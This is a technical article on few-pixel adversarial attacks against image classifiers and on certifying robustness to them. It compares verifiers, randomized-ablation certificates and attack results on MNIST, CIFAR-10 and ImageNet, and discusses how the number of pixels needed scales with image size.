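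Its successor, CoVerD, is designed to use fewer blocks (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024, *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*). Finite geometry gives very small coverings, but only for certain numbers of points, and 784 isn't one of them. CoVerD therefore takes a covering with more points than the image has pixels and deletes the surplus points from every block. Deleting A, B and C from the example above leaves one empty block and the six pairs that can be made from D, E, F and G, so every pair is still covered.

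Shapira and colleagues describe one run on an MNIST image with $k=4$, where there are about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels to cover. CoVerD first tested random blocks and found that the bound succeeded for 94% of blocks with 34 pixels but only 66% of those with 41. It then chose a covering of 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels over one of 137,561 blocks averaging 41, because fewer blocks would need splitting. CoVerD completed the proof in 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs, with 659,326 bound computations and without using the exact solver.

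Each extra pixel multiplies the number of pixel sets to check on MNIST by more than a hundred. Calzone went up to $k=5$, where it often failed to finish within five hours. CoVerD was 5.1 times as fast on average for images it proved safe at $k=5$, and it proved some MNIST images safe at $k=6$ within 42 minutes. On CIFAR-10 it went only to $k=3$, where proving an image safe took an average of 5.8 million bound computations and about 1,900 runs of the exact solver. At the same $k$, proving an image safe for a similar small MNIST network took about 9,900 bound computations and almost no solver runs.

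### Tighter bounds

CoVerD's bound allows every pixel in a block to change, although an attacker may change only $k$ of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen avoid this by adding up only the $k$ largest effects. Suppose the propagated bounds show that four pixels could lower a margin of 6 by at most 3, 2, 1 and 1. These total 7, so the old bound cannot verify the block. With $k=2$, the two largest effects total 5, so the new bound can.

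This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests. But the new bound doesn't replace the coverings. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied it directly to whole CIFAR-10 images, with only one pixel allowed to change, it didn't prove any of the 61 safe images safe.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) also splits the problem by which pixels are among the changed ones. In the same example, if one of the two changed pixels is the last one, whose effect is at most 1, the margin can fall by at most 3 + 1 = 4. This single proof covers every pair that includes the last pixel. The verifier samples both ways of splitting and picks the one it predicts will be faster for the image.

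Deng and colleagues ran 740 test cases with $k=5$, using nine small MNIST networks and two for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. With 30 minutes per case, FocusBranch proved 641 safe. CoVerD proved 100, or 375 with the tighter bound.

### Where attacks and proofs meet

The 740 cases were images that the σ-zero attack had failed to flip within five pixels. Deng and colleagues ran the attack first and attempted proofs only for the remaining images, so their results give both upper and lower bounds on the pixel counts for the same ordinary networks.

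At $k=3$, σ-zero left 940 cases unflipped across the eleven networks, and FocusBranch proved all of them safe, so the attack had missed no case that three pixels could flip. At $k=5$, σ-zero flipped 318 of the 1,058 correctly classified images, and another 99 were neither flipped nor proved safe. The true share of images that five pixels can flip is therefore between 30% and 39%.

The table gives image counts for five of the MNIST networks. The last column follows from these counts and, for the second network, also from its 81 images proved safe at $k=4$.

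| MNIST network | Correctly classified | Flipped, k=5 | Proved safe, k=5 | Flipped, k=6 | Proved safe, k=6 | True median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 512 neurons | 100 | 43 | 52 | 54 | 29 | exactly 6 |
| Fully connected, 1,000 neurons | 99 | 31 | 47 | 40 | 13 | at least 5 |
| Convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 98 | 25 | 69 | 34 | 49 | at least 6 |
| Convolutional, 3,604 neurons, adversarially trained | 94 | 27 | 67 | 32 | 55 | at least 7 |
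| Convolutional, 4,504 neurons, adversarially trained | 99 | 23 | 72 | 31 | 41 | at least 6 |

For the first network, the median number of pixels needed to flip an image is exactly six. The attack flips 54 of the 100 images with six pixels or fewer, and the proofs show that 52 images need at least six. This network was trained against sparse changes in a way that makes proofs easier.

Although these proofs are for other networks, they make it unlikely that CornerSearch's MNIST median of 7 pixels is far too high.

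There is much less evidence for CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues tried ten images at $k=3$ on the small network from the one-pixel check, and it classified nine of them correctly. Known attacks flipped four of the nine, FocusBranch proved another four safe, and one remained unresolved. They also tested their largest network, an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, only up to $k=3$, and the eight successful proofs took 13 minutes each on average. The papers on CoVerD and FocusBranch report no results for ImageNet. Ruan and colleagues applied their method to five ImageNet networks, but a 224×224 image already has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels to check in the second round.

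### Voting on random subsets of pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, give certificates on all three datasets for a different kind of classifier. They train a network to classify an image from a small random subset of its pixels, with the missing pixels given a code that differs from every colour, including black. To classify an image, the method runs the network on thousands of random subsets and returns the class predicted most often.

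If an attacker changes a few pixels, most of the subsets don't contain any of them. The network's input for those subsets is exactly the same as before, so those votes can't change. Let $d$ be the number of pixels in the image, $r$ the number kept in each subset, and $k$ the number the attacker changes. The chance that a subset contains at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d-k}{r}}{\binom{d}{r}}.$$

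An attacker can change any class's share of the votes by at most $\Delta$, so the correct class keeps its majority if its share $p$ satisfies $p-\Delta > 0.5$.

For MNIST, $d$ is 784 and the best setting for $r$ is 45. With $k=8$, $\Delta$ is 0.378. If 90% of the votes for an image are correct, at least 52.2% of all votes remain correct after eight pixels change, so the change can't flip the classification. With $k=9$, $\Delta$ rises to 0.414 and the guaranteed share falls to 48.6%, which is below half, so the certificate covers only eight pixels. Levine and Feizi use a cautious lower estimate of $p$ from 10,000 random subsets, so each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence.

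The formula also limits the certificate to 11 pixels when $r=45$, even for a unanimous vote, because $\Delta$ is above 0.5 at $k=12$. The next table gives this limit beside the certified medians, which count misclassified images as failures.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 | 11 |
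| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 | 34 |

The ImageNet results come from 400 images. Misclassified images lower that median considerably. Among the correctly classified images, the median is 33, one below the ceiling, so the vote was almost unanimous for at least half of them.

Keeping more pixels improves the network's accuracy but also makes a changed pixel more likely to be among them. With 100 pixels kept on MNIST, accuracy rises to 98.75% and the median certificate drops to 4 pixels. Marking the missing pixels clearly also matters. A similar method by Lee and colleagues, from the same year, replaced them with random values, which gave the network no way to distinguish them from real pixels. Its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and one channel value on ImageNet.

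These certificates apply to the voting classifier, so they give no lower bound for the ordinary ResNets and other networks that most attacks target. Levine and Feizi note that the 8 pixels certified on MNIST are close to the number that attacks need on unprotected networks, and they take this as a sign that the certificate is tight, but the two counts come from different models.

They also attacked the voting classifier itself, which is a fairer test. The Pointwise attack, with ten restarts on each of 275 MNIST images, needed a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 on an ordinary convolutional network. The true median for the voting classifier probably lies between 9 and 31 pixels. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure. The lower figure comes from the certificate and has little room to rise, because this certificate can't exceed 11 pixels when 45 are kept.

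## Comparing the counts across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A 224×224 ImageNet input has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image and 64 times as many as an MNIST digit. Ten changed pixels are therefore 1.3% of a digit, 1.0% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02% of an ImageNet image. The table shows four attacks' median counts, all of them upper bounds, as shares of the image.

| Attack | Dataset | Networks | Median count | Unit | Total in the image | Share |
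|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | MNIST | Standard | 13 | Pixels | 784 | 1.66% |
| SparseFool | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 11–13 | Pixels | 1,024 | 1.07–1.27% |
| SparseFool | ImageNet | Standard | 90–145 | Pixels | 50,176 or 89,401 | 0.14–0.29% |
| CornerSearch | MNIST | Standard | 7 | Pixels | 784 | 0.89% |
| CornerSearch | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 2 | Pixels | 1,024 | 0.20% |
| CornerSearch | Restricted ImageNet | Unclear | 50 | Pixels | 50,176 | 0.10% |
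| VFGA | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 7–11 | Channel values | 3,072 | 0.23–0.36% |
| VFGA | ImageNet | Standard | 43–64 | Channel values | 150,528 or 268,203 | 0.02–0.03% |
| σ-zero | MNIST | Adversarially trained | 9–16 | Channel values | 784 | 1.1–2.0% |
| σ-zero | CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 10–32 | Channel values | 3,072 | 0.33–1.0% |
| σ-zero | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5 | Channel values | 3,072 | 0.16% |
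| σ-zero | ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 0–23 | Channel values | 150,528 | 0–0.015% |
| σ-zero | ImageNet | Standard | 5 | Channel values | 150,528 | 0.003% |

The share of the image that must change falls for every attack as the images get larger. This is weak evidence of anything, because the share would fall 49-fold between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even if the count stayed the same. The counts show no consistent trend across attacks. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the count rises 7 to 13 times for SparseFool, 25 times for CornerSearch and 4 to 9 times for VFGA, but σ-zero needs to change five channel values on a standard network for both datasets. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, SparseFool's count hardly changes and CornerSearch's falls.

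### Checking the conversions

*SparseFool* gives its results only as percentages, which it defines as shares of the image's pixels. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this definition. Out of 1,024 pixels, SparseFool's 1.07%, 1.27% and 2.44% (the last on an adversarially trained network) correspond to 11, 13 and 25 pixels, and JSMA's 2.25% and 3.91% in the same test correspond to 23 and 40. If the percentages were shares of the 3,072 channel values, each would have a one-in-three chance of matching a whole number of pixels, and all five would match about once in 240 cases.

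The paper doesn't state the input size for Inception-v3. At the network's usual 299×299 pixels, the median of 0.14% is about 125 pixels. At 224×224 it would be about 70 pixels, which would lower the bottom of SparseFool's ImageNet range from 90 to about 70.

SparseFool's settings also differ between datasets, with λ set to 1 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10. A larger λ means more changed pixels, so part of the CIFAR-10 count may come from the setting.

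σ-zero's five channel values lie in two to five pixels, which is 0.2% to 0.5% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 0.004% to 0.01% on ImageNet.

### Misclassified images that count as zero

σ-zero's flat count comes partly from the zeros that Cinà and colleagues enter for images misclassified before the attack. These zeros also show up in their success rates. After only 100 steps, for example, the PDPGD attack had a success rate of 10.31% within 24 changes on the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, and the same rate within 50. The network is 89.69% accurate, so 10.31% is exactly the share of images that it gets wrong without any attack.

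Suppose a network classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly. The other 300 enter the ranking as zeros, so the image at rank 500 is only the 200th of the 700 correctly classified ones. The published median is then the number of changes that flips the easiest 29% of those images, not half of them. For a network with accuracy $a$, the published median falls at the fraction

$$\frac{a-0.5}{a} = 1-\frac{1}{2a}$$

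of the correctly classified images, counted from the easiest. The median of the correctly classified images is higher up, at the fraction $1-a/2$ of all images. For the 70% network, that is the number of changes at which the overall success rate reaches 65%.

Cinà and colleagues report success rates at 24 and 50 changes, which show roughly where that median lies. In the table below, the accuracies of the two L1-trained networks come from PDPGD's success rates after 100 steps, and the paper lists the others.

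| Network | Accuracy | Published median | Percentile among correctly classified images | Median for correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.8% | 5 | 47th | 5–24 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 89.7% | 11 | 44th | 11–24 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks (first network) | 76.2% | 20 | 34th | 25–50 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks (second network) | 87.1% | 32 | 43rd | 32–50 |
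| ImageNet, standard ResNet-18 | 76.5% | 5 | 35th | 5–24 |
| ImageNet, robust to L∞ | 62.6% | 3 | 20th | 3–24 |
| ImageNet, robust to L∞ | 76.9% | 13 | 35th | 13–24 |
| ImageNet, robust to L∞ | 72.3% | 23 | 31st | 25–50 |

The correction is small on the standard CIFAR-10 network, where the median probably stays close to 5. It is much larger on the standard ImageNet network, where the median for correctly classified images is about 12 if the success rate rises evenly between 5 and 24 changes. Although both medians are 5 before the correction, the count is therefore probably about twice as high on ImageNet.

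The listed ImageNet accuracies may be too high for the images that Cinà and colleagues attacked. Two more robust networks, listed as 55.6% and 64.0% accurate, have published medians of 0, which means they misclassified about half of the 1,000 images before the attack. At their listed accuracies, they would misclassify only 444 and 360, and sampling error would rarely add more than about 30.

The standard ResNet-18 can't have been much less accurate than listed, though. In a short run of another attack, EAD, it misclassified 34.7% of the images within 24 changes. That figure includes any images it misclassified before the attack, so its accuracy was at least 65.3%. At that accuracy, σ-zero's published median would be the 23rd percentile for correctly classified images, and their median would be about 15 changes instead of 12.

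The same correction explains most of a disagreement about VFGA. Césaire and colleagues' ImageNet medians of 43 and 64 leave out misclassified images, while Cinà and colleagues' median of 14 counts them as zeros. In Cinà and colleagues' test, VFGA succeeded on 57.9% of images within 24 changes and 72.5% within 50. Excluding the misclassified images puts the median between 25 and 50, a range that includes Césaire and colleagues' figure of 43 for VGG-16.

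### Different training and different numbers of classes

The kinds of network attacked differ across the datasets. For example, σ-zero's MNIST counts come only from adversarially trained networks, so they are not comparable with the 5 changes on a standard CIFAR-10 network.

Training can change the results a lot, even within one dataset. Croce and Hein attacked five CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, allowing CornerSearch to change ten pixels. Robust accuracy was 2.2% for the standard network, 10.8% for one trained against L∞ attacks, 13.8% for one trained against L2 attacks, and 46.0% for one trained against sparse attacks. The fifth network, trained against sparse changes that are hard to see, reached only 5.6%.

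ImageNet's larger number of classes, by contrast, probably makes its images easier to flip. An untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, many of them for objects that look alike. In one example in *SparseFool*, the predicted label changes from chihuahua to French bulldog, which would not be an error for a network that only had to recognise dogs.

Restricted ImageNet has only nine broad classes, which removes most of this difference. Croce and Hein also left out misclassified images on all three datasets, so CornerSearch's medians don't include the zeros that distort σ-zero's. The networks have similar accuracies, 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on Restricted ImageNet. CornerSearch's median still rises from 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 to 50 on Restricted ImageNet, while the share of the image changed only halves.

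This rise could also come from the difference in networks, since the CIFAR-10 network is a Network in Network and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50. Croce and Hein took the ResNet-50 from earlier work on adversarial robustness and don't say whether it was adversarially trained. CornerSearch may also miss the smallest change more often on larger images, because it has many more combinations to search.

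Results for PGD0 also suggest that more classes make a network easier to flip. On the nine-class ResNet-50, PGD0 flipped 39.3% of the images by changing 100 pixels. On a standard ResNet-50 with all 1,000 classes, changing only 50 pixels flipped about 37% of the correctly classified images in one paper's tests and about 75% in another's, assuming an accuracy of 76%. This comparison is rough because the gap between those two figures comes mostly from the attack's settings.

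MNIST and CIFAR-10 show how much image content can matter. Croce and Hein used the same architecture for both, adapted to the input size, and both datasets have ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1.3 times as many pixels as an MNIST image, but CornerSearch's median falls from 7 pixels on MNIST to 2 on CIFAR-10, the Pointwise attack's from 8 to 3 and the Carlini–Wagner attack's from 44 to 11. Colour explains some of the difference, but not all of it for the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose 11 colour pixels contain 33 values, still fewer than the 44 greyscale values on MNIST.

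### Standard networks under the same attack

A fairer comparison uses one attack on standard networks and compares the pixel budgets that leave the same share of correctly classified images unflipped. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the results needed for GRS on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and an ImageNet ResNet-50. It doesn't give the networks' accuracies before the attack, so the calculation here assumes 93.0% for CIFAR-10 and 76.2% for ImageNet, the figures for ordinary networks in Levine and Feizi's tests.

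With five pixels, GRS leaves 6.0% of all CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, or 6.5% of those the network classified correctly before the attack. On ImageNet, 20 pixels leave 17.2% of all images correctly classified (22.6% of those originally correct), and 50 pixels leave 3.3% (4.3%). Reaching the same 6.5% on ImageNet would therefore take between 20 and 50 pixels. The estimate is about 43 if robust accuracy falls by the same factor with each extra pixel, or 47 if it falls by the same amount.

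Five pixels are 0.49% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 43 pixels are 0.086% of an ImageNet image. The ImageNet count is about 8.6 times as large, but it is a 5.7 times smaller share of the image.

The ratio depends on which images the comparison uses:

| Correctly classified images left | CIFAR-10 pixels | ImageNet pixels | Rise in the count | Fall in the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 23% | 3 | 20 | 6.7 times | 7.4 times |
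| 6.5% | 5 | About 43 | 8.6 times | 5.7 times |
| About 0.8% | 8 | More than 100 | More than 12.5 times | Less than 3.9 times |

GRS leaves 23.4% of the correctly classified images unflipped at 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% at 20 pixels on ImageNet, so these two counts can be matched without interpolation. The results at three and eight pixels come from the earlier variant of GRS, but the two variants gave the same robust accuracy on the ImageNet network at both 20 and 100 pixels.

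The gap between the datasets seems larger for images that are harder to flip. But the last row is uncertain because it compares seven surviving images out of 1,000 on CIFAR-10 with nine out of 1,000 on ImageNet.

These budgets are upper bounds, but the ratio between them could be too high or too low. If GRS misses more small changes on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, the true ratio is lower. Other strong attacks give similar results. For five CIFAR-10 pixels, the matching ImageNet budget is about 41 pixels with the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack, 49 with Sparse-RS, and 39 when GRS and the ensemble are pooled.

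The comparison can look very different with a weak attack. PGD0 fails to flip about 25% of the correctly classified images with five pixels on CIFAR-10, but about 63% with 50 pixels on ImageNet. Using PGD0 alone would suggest that the number of pixels needed rises more than tenfold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate resolution

Comparing datasets can't isolate the effect of resolution, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ in the content of their photographs, the number of classes, and the networks used and their accuracy. The matched GRS comparison holds the attack and the type of training (standard or adversarial) constant and corrects approximately for accuracy, but it still compares a ResNet-18 on ten classes with a ResNet-50 on 1,000.

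*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes one pair of networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two XCiT-S12 vision transformers trained against L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, changing 20 pixels reduces robust accuracy to 8.5%. On ImageNet, changing 20 pixels reduces it to 44.6%, and changing 100 reduces it to 14.5%. Because the ImageNet network also starts from a lower accuracy, matching the CIFAR-10 result must take more than 100 pixels, over five times as many. The count therefore also rises when the architecture stays the same, but the images and classes still differ. Isolating the effect of resolution would require networks trained on the same photographs and classes at several sizes.

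## Why the fraction shrinks as images grow

The simplest way to describe the effect of image size is to assume that the pixel count grows as a power of the number of pixels $d$:

$$\text{count} \propto d^{\,a}, \qquad \text{fraction of the image} \propto d^{\,a-1}.$$

If $a=1$, the count grows in proportion to $d$ and the fraction stays constant. If $a=0$, the count stays constant and the fraction falls as $1/d$. For any value in between, the count rises while the fraction falls. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, $d$ grows 49-fold, so $a=1/2$ would mean a count seven times as large and a fraction one-seventh as large.

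### Copying every pixel

The exponent depends on the classifier, and it can take either extreme value even when the larger image adds no detail. Suppose someone enlarges a 32×32 image to 224×224 by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block. A classifier built for the small image can use either the 1,024 block averages or only the top-left pixel of each block, ignoring the other 48. On clean images the two versions give identical outputs, so they are equally accurate.

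They respond very differently to sparse changes. Take an image whose label flips when five of its original pixels go from black to white:

| Classifier | Pixels to change | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 32×32 | 5 | 0.49% |
| Averages each 7×7 block | 245 | 0.49% |
| Uses one pixel per block | 5 | 0.01% |

An attacker has to change all 49 pixels in a block to turn its average from black to white. In general, flipping the averaging classifier takes $b^2$ times as many changes for blocks of $b×b$ pixels, which gives $a=1$. The factor is somewhat smaller if the original pixels don't have to move across their whole range. For example, an average of 0.6 takes 30 white pixels in a black 7×7 block and 118 in a 14×14 block, so the count still grows almost exactly in proportion to the block's area. Flipping the classifier that uses one pixel per block never takes more than the original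 five changes, so $a=0$.

A third version could take the brightest pixel in each block, as the max-pooling layers of many networks do with the outputs of earlier layers. One white pixel would then be enough to brighten a block, but darkening it would take $b^2$ changes.

The exponent therefore depends on how much each pixel influences the network's output as the number of pixels grows, not on image size alone.

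### Random weights and the square root

Theory gives a definite answer for untrained networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) starts from a single unit that adds up $d$ weighted pixels. The initial weights are usually drawn at random with variance proportional to $1/d$, so that the sum has about the same size for small and large images. A typical weight is therefore of order $1/\sqrt d$.

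The gradient of this unit is simply its list of weights. Its L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, is of order

$$d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \sqrt d .$$

An attack that shifts every pixel by a tiny amount, each in its most harmful direction, therefore has more effect on a larger image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, fully connected or convolutional, of any depth. The proof doesn't cover residual networks.

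Their theorem concerns attacks that change every pixel, but it also suggests an exponent for sparse ones. If one pixel can move the margin by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$, and the margin itself doesn't depend on the image size, then

$$\text{count} \approx \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{effect of one pixel}} \propto \sqrt d, \qquad \text{fraction} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

This inference is rough because it assumes the gradient stays valid when a pixel moves across its whole range, which earlier measurements on trained networks contradict. It also uses a typical gradient entry, whereas a sparse attack looks for the largest ones.

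De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, deal with the second problem and prove a result about the count itself. They consider very wide random networks that sort inputs into two classes, where each input value is either −1 or 1. For large $d$, the average number of values that must change to flip the label is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\pi \ln d}} .$$

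Their informal argument shows where the logarithm comes from. If the network is scaled so that its output is typically about 1 in size, flipping one of 784 inputs changes the output by about $2/\sqrt{784} = 0.07$. An attacker can pick the best of the 784 flips, and the largest of that many random effects is about $\sqrt{2\ln 784} = 3.7$ times the typical one, or 0.26. About four such flips bring the output to zero, close to the 4.3 given by the exact formula.

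The logarithm makes the growth slightly slower than a square root. From 1,024 to 50,176 inputs, the formula rises by a factor of 5.6 instead of 7, and the fraction of inputs that must change falls by a factor of 8.7. De Palma and colleagues prove that the number of random flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to $d$, and in their simulations it was about a third of all inputs. The gap between the number of chosen flips and the number of random flips needed therefore widens as the input grows.

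Simulations on random networks with two hidden layers and about 100 or more inputs matched the formula to within 1.5%. The search was greedy, so its counts are upper bounds, but De Palma and colleagues also checked every combination of flips on shorter inputs. There, a single flip was enough to change the classification for 45.4% of inputs of length 50 and 29.1% of those of length 150. The greedy search gave similar percentages.

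They then trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with every pixel reduced to black or white. Correctly classified test images needed 10.5 flips on average, while random patterns of black and white pixels needed about 4.3, the same as in an untrained network. Training more than doubled the count for real digits. They conclude that the scaling survives training, but all the trained networks had 784 inputs, so the results can't be used to estimate the scaling exponent.

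*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proves that, for inputs that may take any value, the L1 distance to the nearest label change is at least of order $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithmic factors. Changing a pixel value between 0 and 1 adds at most 1 to this distance, so the number of changed values must also be at least of order $\sqrt d$. This lower bound requires the number of positions left before the network's final, fully connected part to grow with the image. If a network always shrinks the image to the same small grid, the guarantee stops growing.

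The theorem is informative about the rate of growth, but its guarantee is too loose to give a useful pixel count for a particular image. For an all-white image of 224×224 colour pixels, the formula ensures, with 50% probability, only that the changes must add up to more than 0.89, and a single changed value could satisfy that.

The square-root scaling does not hold for networks in which average pooling alone shrinks the image to one value per channel. In a variant of the theorem, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that the entries of the gradient then fall as $1/d$. By the same rough inference, the number of pixels that must change would grow in proportion to $d$, as it does for the classifier that averages blocks.

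On CIFAR-10, trained networks with average pooling resisted attacks on all pixels better than networks with max-pooling or with strided convolutions, which skip positions to shrink the image. But the average-pooling networks were still more vulnerable than the theorem suggests, and training had made their gradients about ten times as large as at initialisation.

### What training does to the size effect

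Training can change the weights in ways the theorems don't cover. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. The networks had the same number of parameters. For the larger images, they spread out the filters to cover the same part of the picture.

After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew linearly with $\sqrt d$, and so did the networks' vulnerability to small changes in every pixel. Accuracy on clean images was the same at all image sizes. Adversarial training weakened the growth, and enough of it stopped the growth entirely, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. On the training images, the gradients became independent of image size even without adversarial training.

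Enlarging images by copying pixels is an artificial test, because a real photograph gains detail at higher resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes, which they shrank from 256 pixels a side. The growth with image size was essentially the same as with copied pixels.

These results support square-root scaling for the average gradient entry in ordinary training. They are weaker evidence that it holds for sparse attacks, which depend on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the image. If the spread had the same shape at every image size, the ratio of the gradient's L1 norm to its L2 norm would grow as $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it didn't, so the largest entries may scale differently from the average.

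The size effect also depends on ordinary training choices. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels and trained a linear model on each size. They shifted every pixel by the same small amount in its most harmful direction. The table gives the resulting accuracy with and without weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The percentages for enlarged digits are calculated from the paper's ratios to the 28×28 result.

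| Image size | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 53.9% | – |
| 56×56 | 18% | 53% |
| 84×84 | 5% | 52% |
| 112×112 | about 5% | 54% |

The penalty strength rose with image size, from 0.01 to 0.05. Accuracy on clean images fell by little more than 1% even at the largest size.

Galloway and colleagues attribute the effect to the scale of the training loss, which grows with input size unless weight decay corrects it. The copied pixels suggest a second reason. All copies of a pixel have the same value in the training data, so training adjusts their first-layer weights by the same amount and never removes the random differences from initialisation. These differences cancel out on a clean image, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies separately. Weight decay shrinks the differences towards zero because the training data doesn't counteract it, so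 every copy ends up with nearly the same weight. The model then averages its blocks, which is the case with $a=1$.

This explanation depends on exact copies, so it may not apply to real high-resolution photographs. The experimental result also held for a network with two hidden layers. Without weight decay, its accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% on digits 28 pixels a side to 53.2% at 56 pixels and 47.6% at 84. With weight decay, it was 87.9% at both larger sizes.

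Galloway and colleagues also argue that batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network during training, confounded the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. In their tests, it greatly increased vulnerability at every input size. They conclude that vulnerability has no inherent relationship to input size, which is consistent with the example of the two classifiers for copied pixels. If they are right, the square-root relationship holds for a common way of initialising and training networks, and other choices could give a different exponent.

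### About as many changes as classes

By contrast, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that changing about $m$ input values should be enough to make a network with $m$ classes produce any chosen label, however many inputs it has.

A linear example shows the idea. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives an image the scores 5 and 3, and an attacker wants the scores 3 and 5. Pixels A and B are both black, with value 0. Raising A by 1 adds 1 to the first score and 2 to the second. Raising B by 1 subtracts 2 from the first score and 1 from the second. If $s$ and $t$ are the changes to A and B, the attacker needs

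$$s-2t=-2, \qquad 2s-t=2,$$

which has the solution $s=t=2$. Two scores give two equations, and two pixels supply the two unknowns. The image could have a million more pixels without affecting the solution.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the same method works over a short distance. Shamir and colleagues choose $m$ inputs and change them to move the original image's scores step by step towards those of an image in the target class. Whenever the image enters a new linear piece, they solve the equations again for the same inputs. The L0 distance stays at $m$ however many steps the path takes, because it counts the changed inputs and ignores the size of each change. One additional input helps the search cross boundaries between pieces where it would otherwise get stuck.

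Changing the same 11 pixels in different ways could make an MNIST network with 95.7% accuracy classify a 7 as any other digit. No solution was found with ten pixels.

The argument assumes that inputs can take any real value, so Shamir and colleagues say it doesn't apply directly to images. In the linear example, both pixels would need the value 2, twice as bright as white. If the image contained more pixels with the same weights as A and B, an attacker could reach the same scores by turning two pixels of each kind white, four in total.

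With this restriction, the count grows with the square root of the image size. If the image becomes 49 times as large and the weights shrink to a seventh, changing two pixels is still enough when their values are unlimited, but each must now rise by 14. With valid colours, the attacker needs 14 pixels of each kind, or 28 instead of four, which is seven times as many. The count can stay constant only if the size of each change can grow without limit.

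Without that range, a larger input can make the task easier. Shamir and colleagues consider 20 random flat boundaries that divide the input space into about a million cells. Changing one coordinate is likely to be enough to reach any chosen cell only if the input has about a million coordinates. Changing two is usually enough once it has more than about 250.

### The predictions and the dataset comparison

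A measured ratio between two counts converts into an exponent. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it is

$$a = \frac{\ln(\text{ratio of counts})}{\ln 49} .$$

The matched GRS comparison gave ratios of 6.7 and 8.6, which correspond to exponents of 0.49 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 of a square root. For the hardest images to flip, the ratio was above 12.5, which puts the exponent above 0.65. Exponents for other attacks range from about 0.2 or 0.3 for σ-zero, after correcting for misclassified images, to 0.83 for CornerSearch.

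The agreement with GRS is encouraging but could be partly a coincidence. The datasets also differ in their number of classes, and GRS may miss more small changes on the larger images.

The prediction from the number of classes is harder to test on these two datasets, because it allows about 10 changes on CIFAR-10 and about 1,000 on ImageNet. Actual counts on ImageNet are far lower, but this doesn't contradict the prediction, which is for how many changes are enough to control every score, and flipping a label is much easier than that.

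Restricted ImageNet is a better test because it has only nine classes. CornerSearch needed to change a median of 50 pixels there, whereas about ten should be enough if the number of classes alone set the count. Either CornerSearch missed much smaller solutions on the larger images or, as the linear example suggests, the limited range of pixel values makes the count grow with image size.

### The same photographs at four sizes

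The largest controlled study of image size is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026). It used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to match to their generator. The researchers shrank the images in each collection to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each collection and size, they trained four kinds of network, once without a defence and once with each of three defences, for a total of 192 models.

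The attack could change every pixel but was designed to keep the changes small. For each model, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the mean squared distortion that was enough to flip 90% of the correctly classified images. This distortion is the average of the squared changes over all channel values. For the most robust model at each size, it fell about 6-fold on the food images and more than 20-fold on the generated images as image size grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side.

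The study concludes that adversarial examples become easier to make as images grow. This conclusion can't be based on the usual theorems about high-dimensional spaces, because they assume that each class is spread smoothly over the space of possible images, and the study found that real classes occupy tiny parts of that space.

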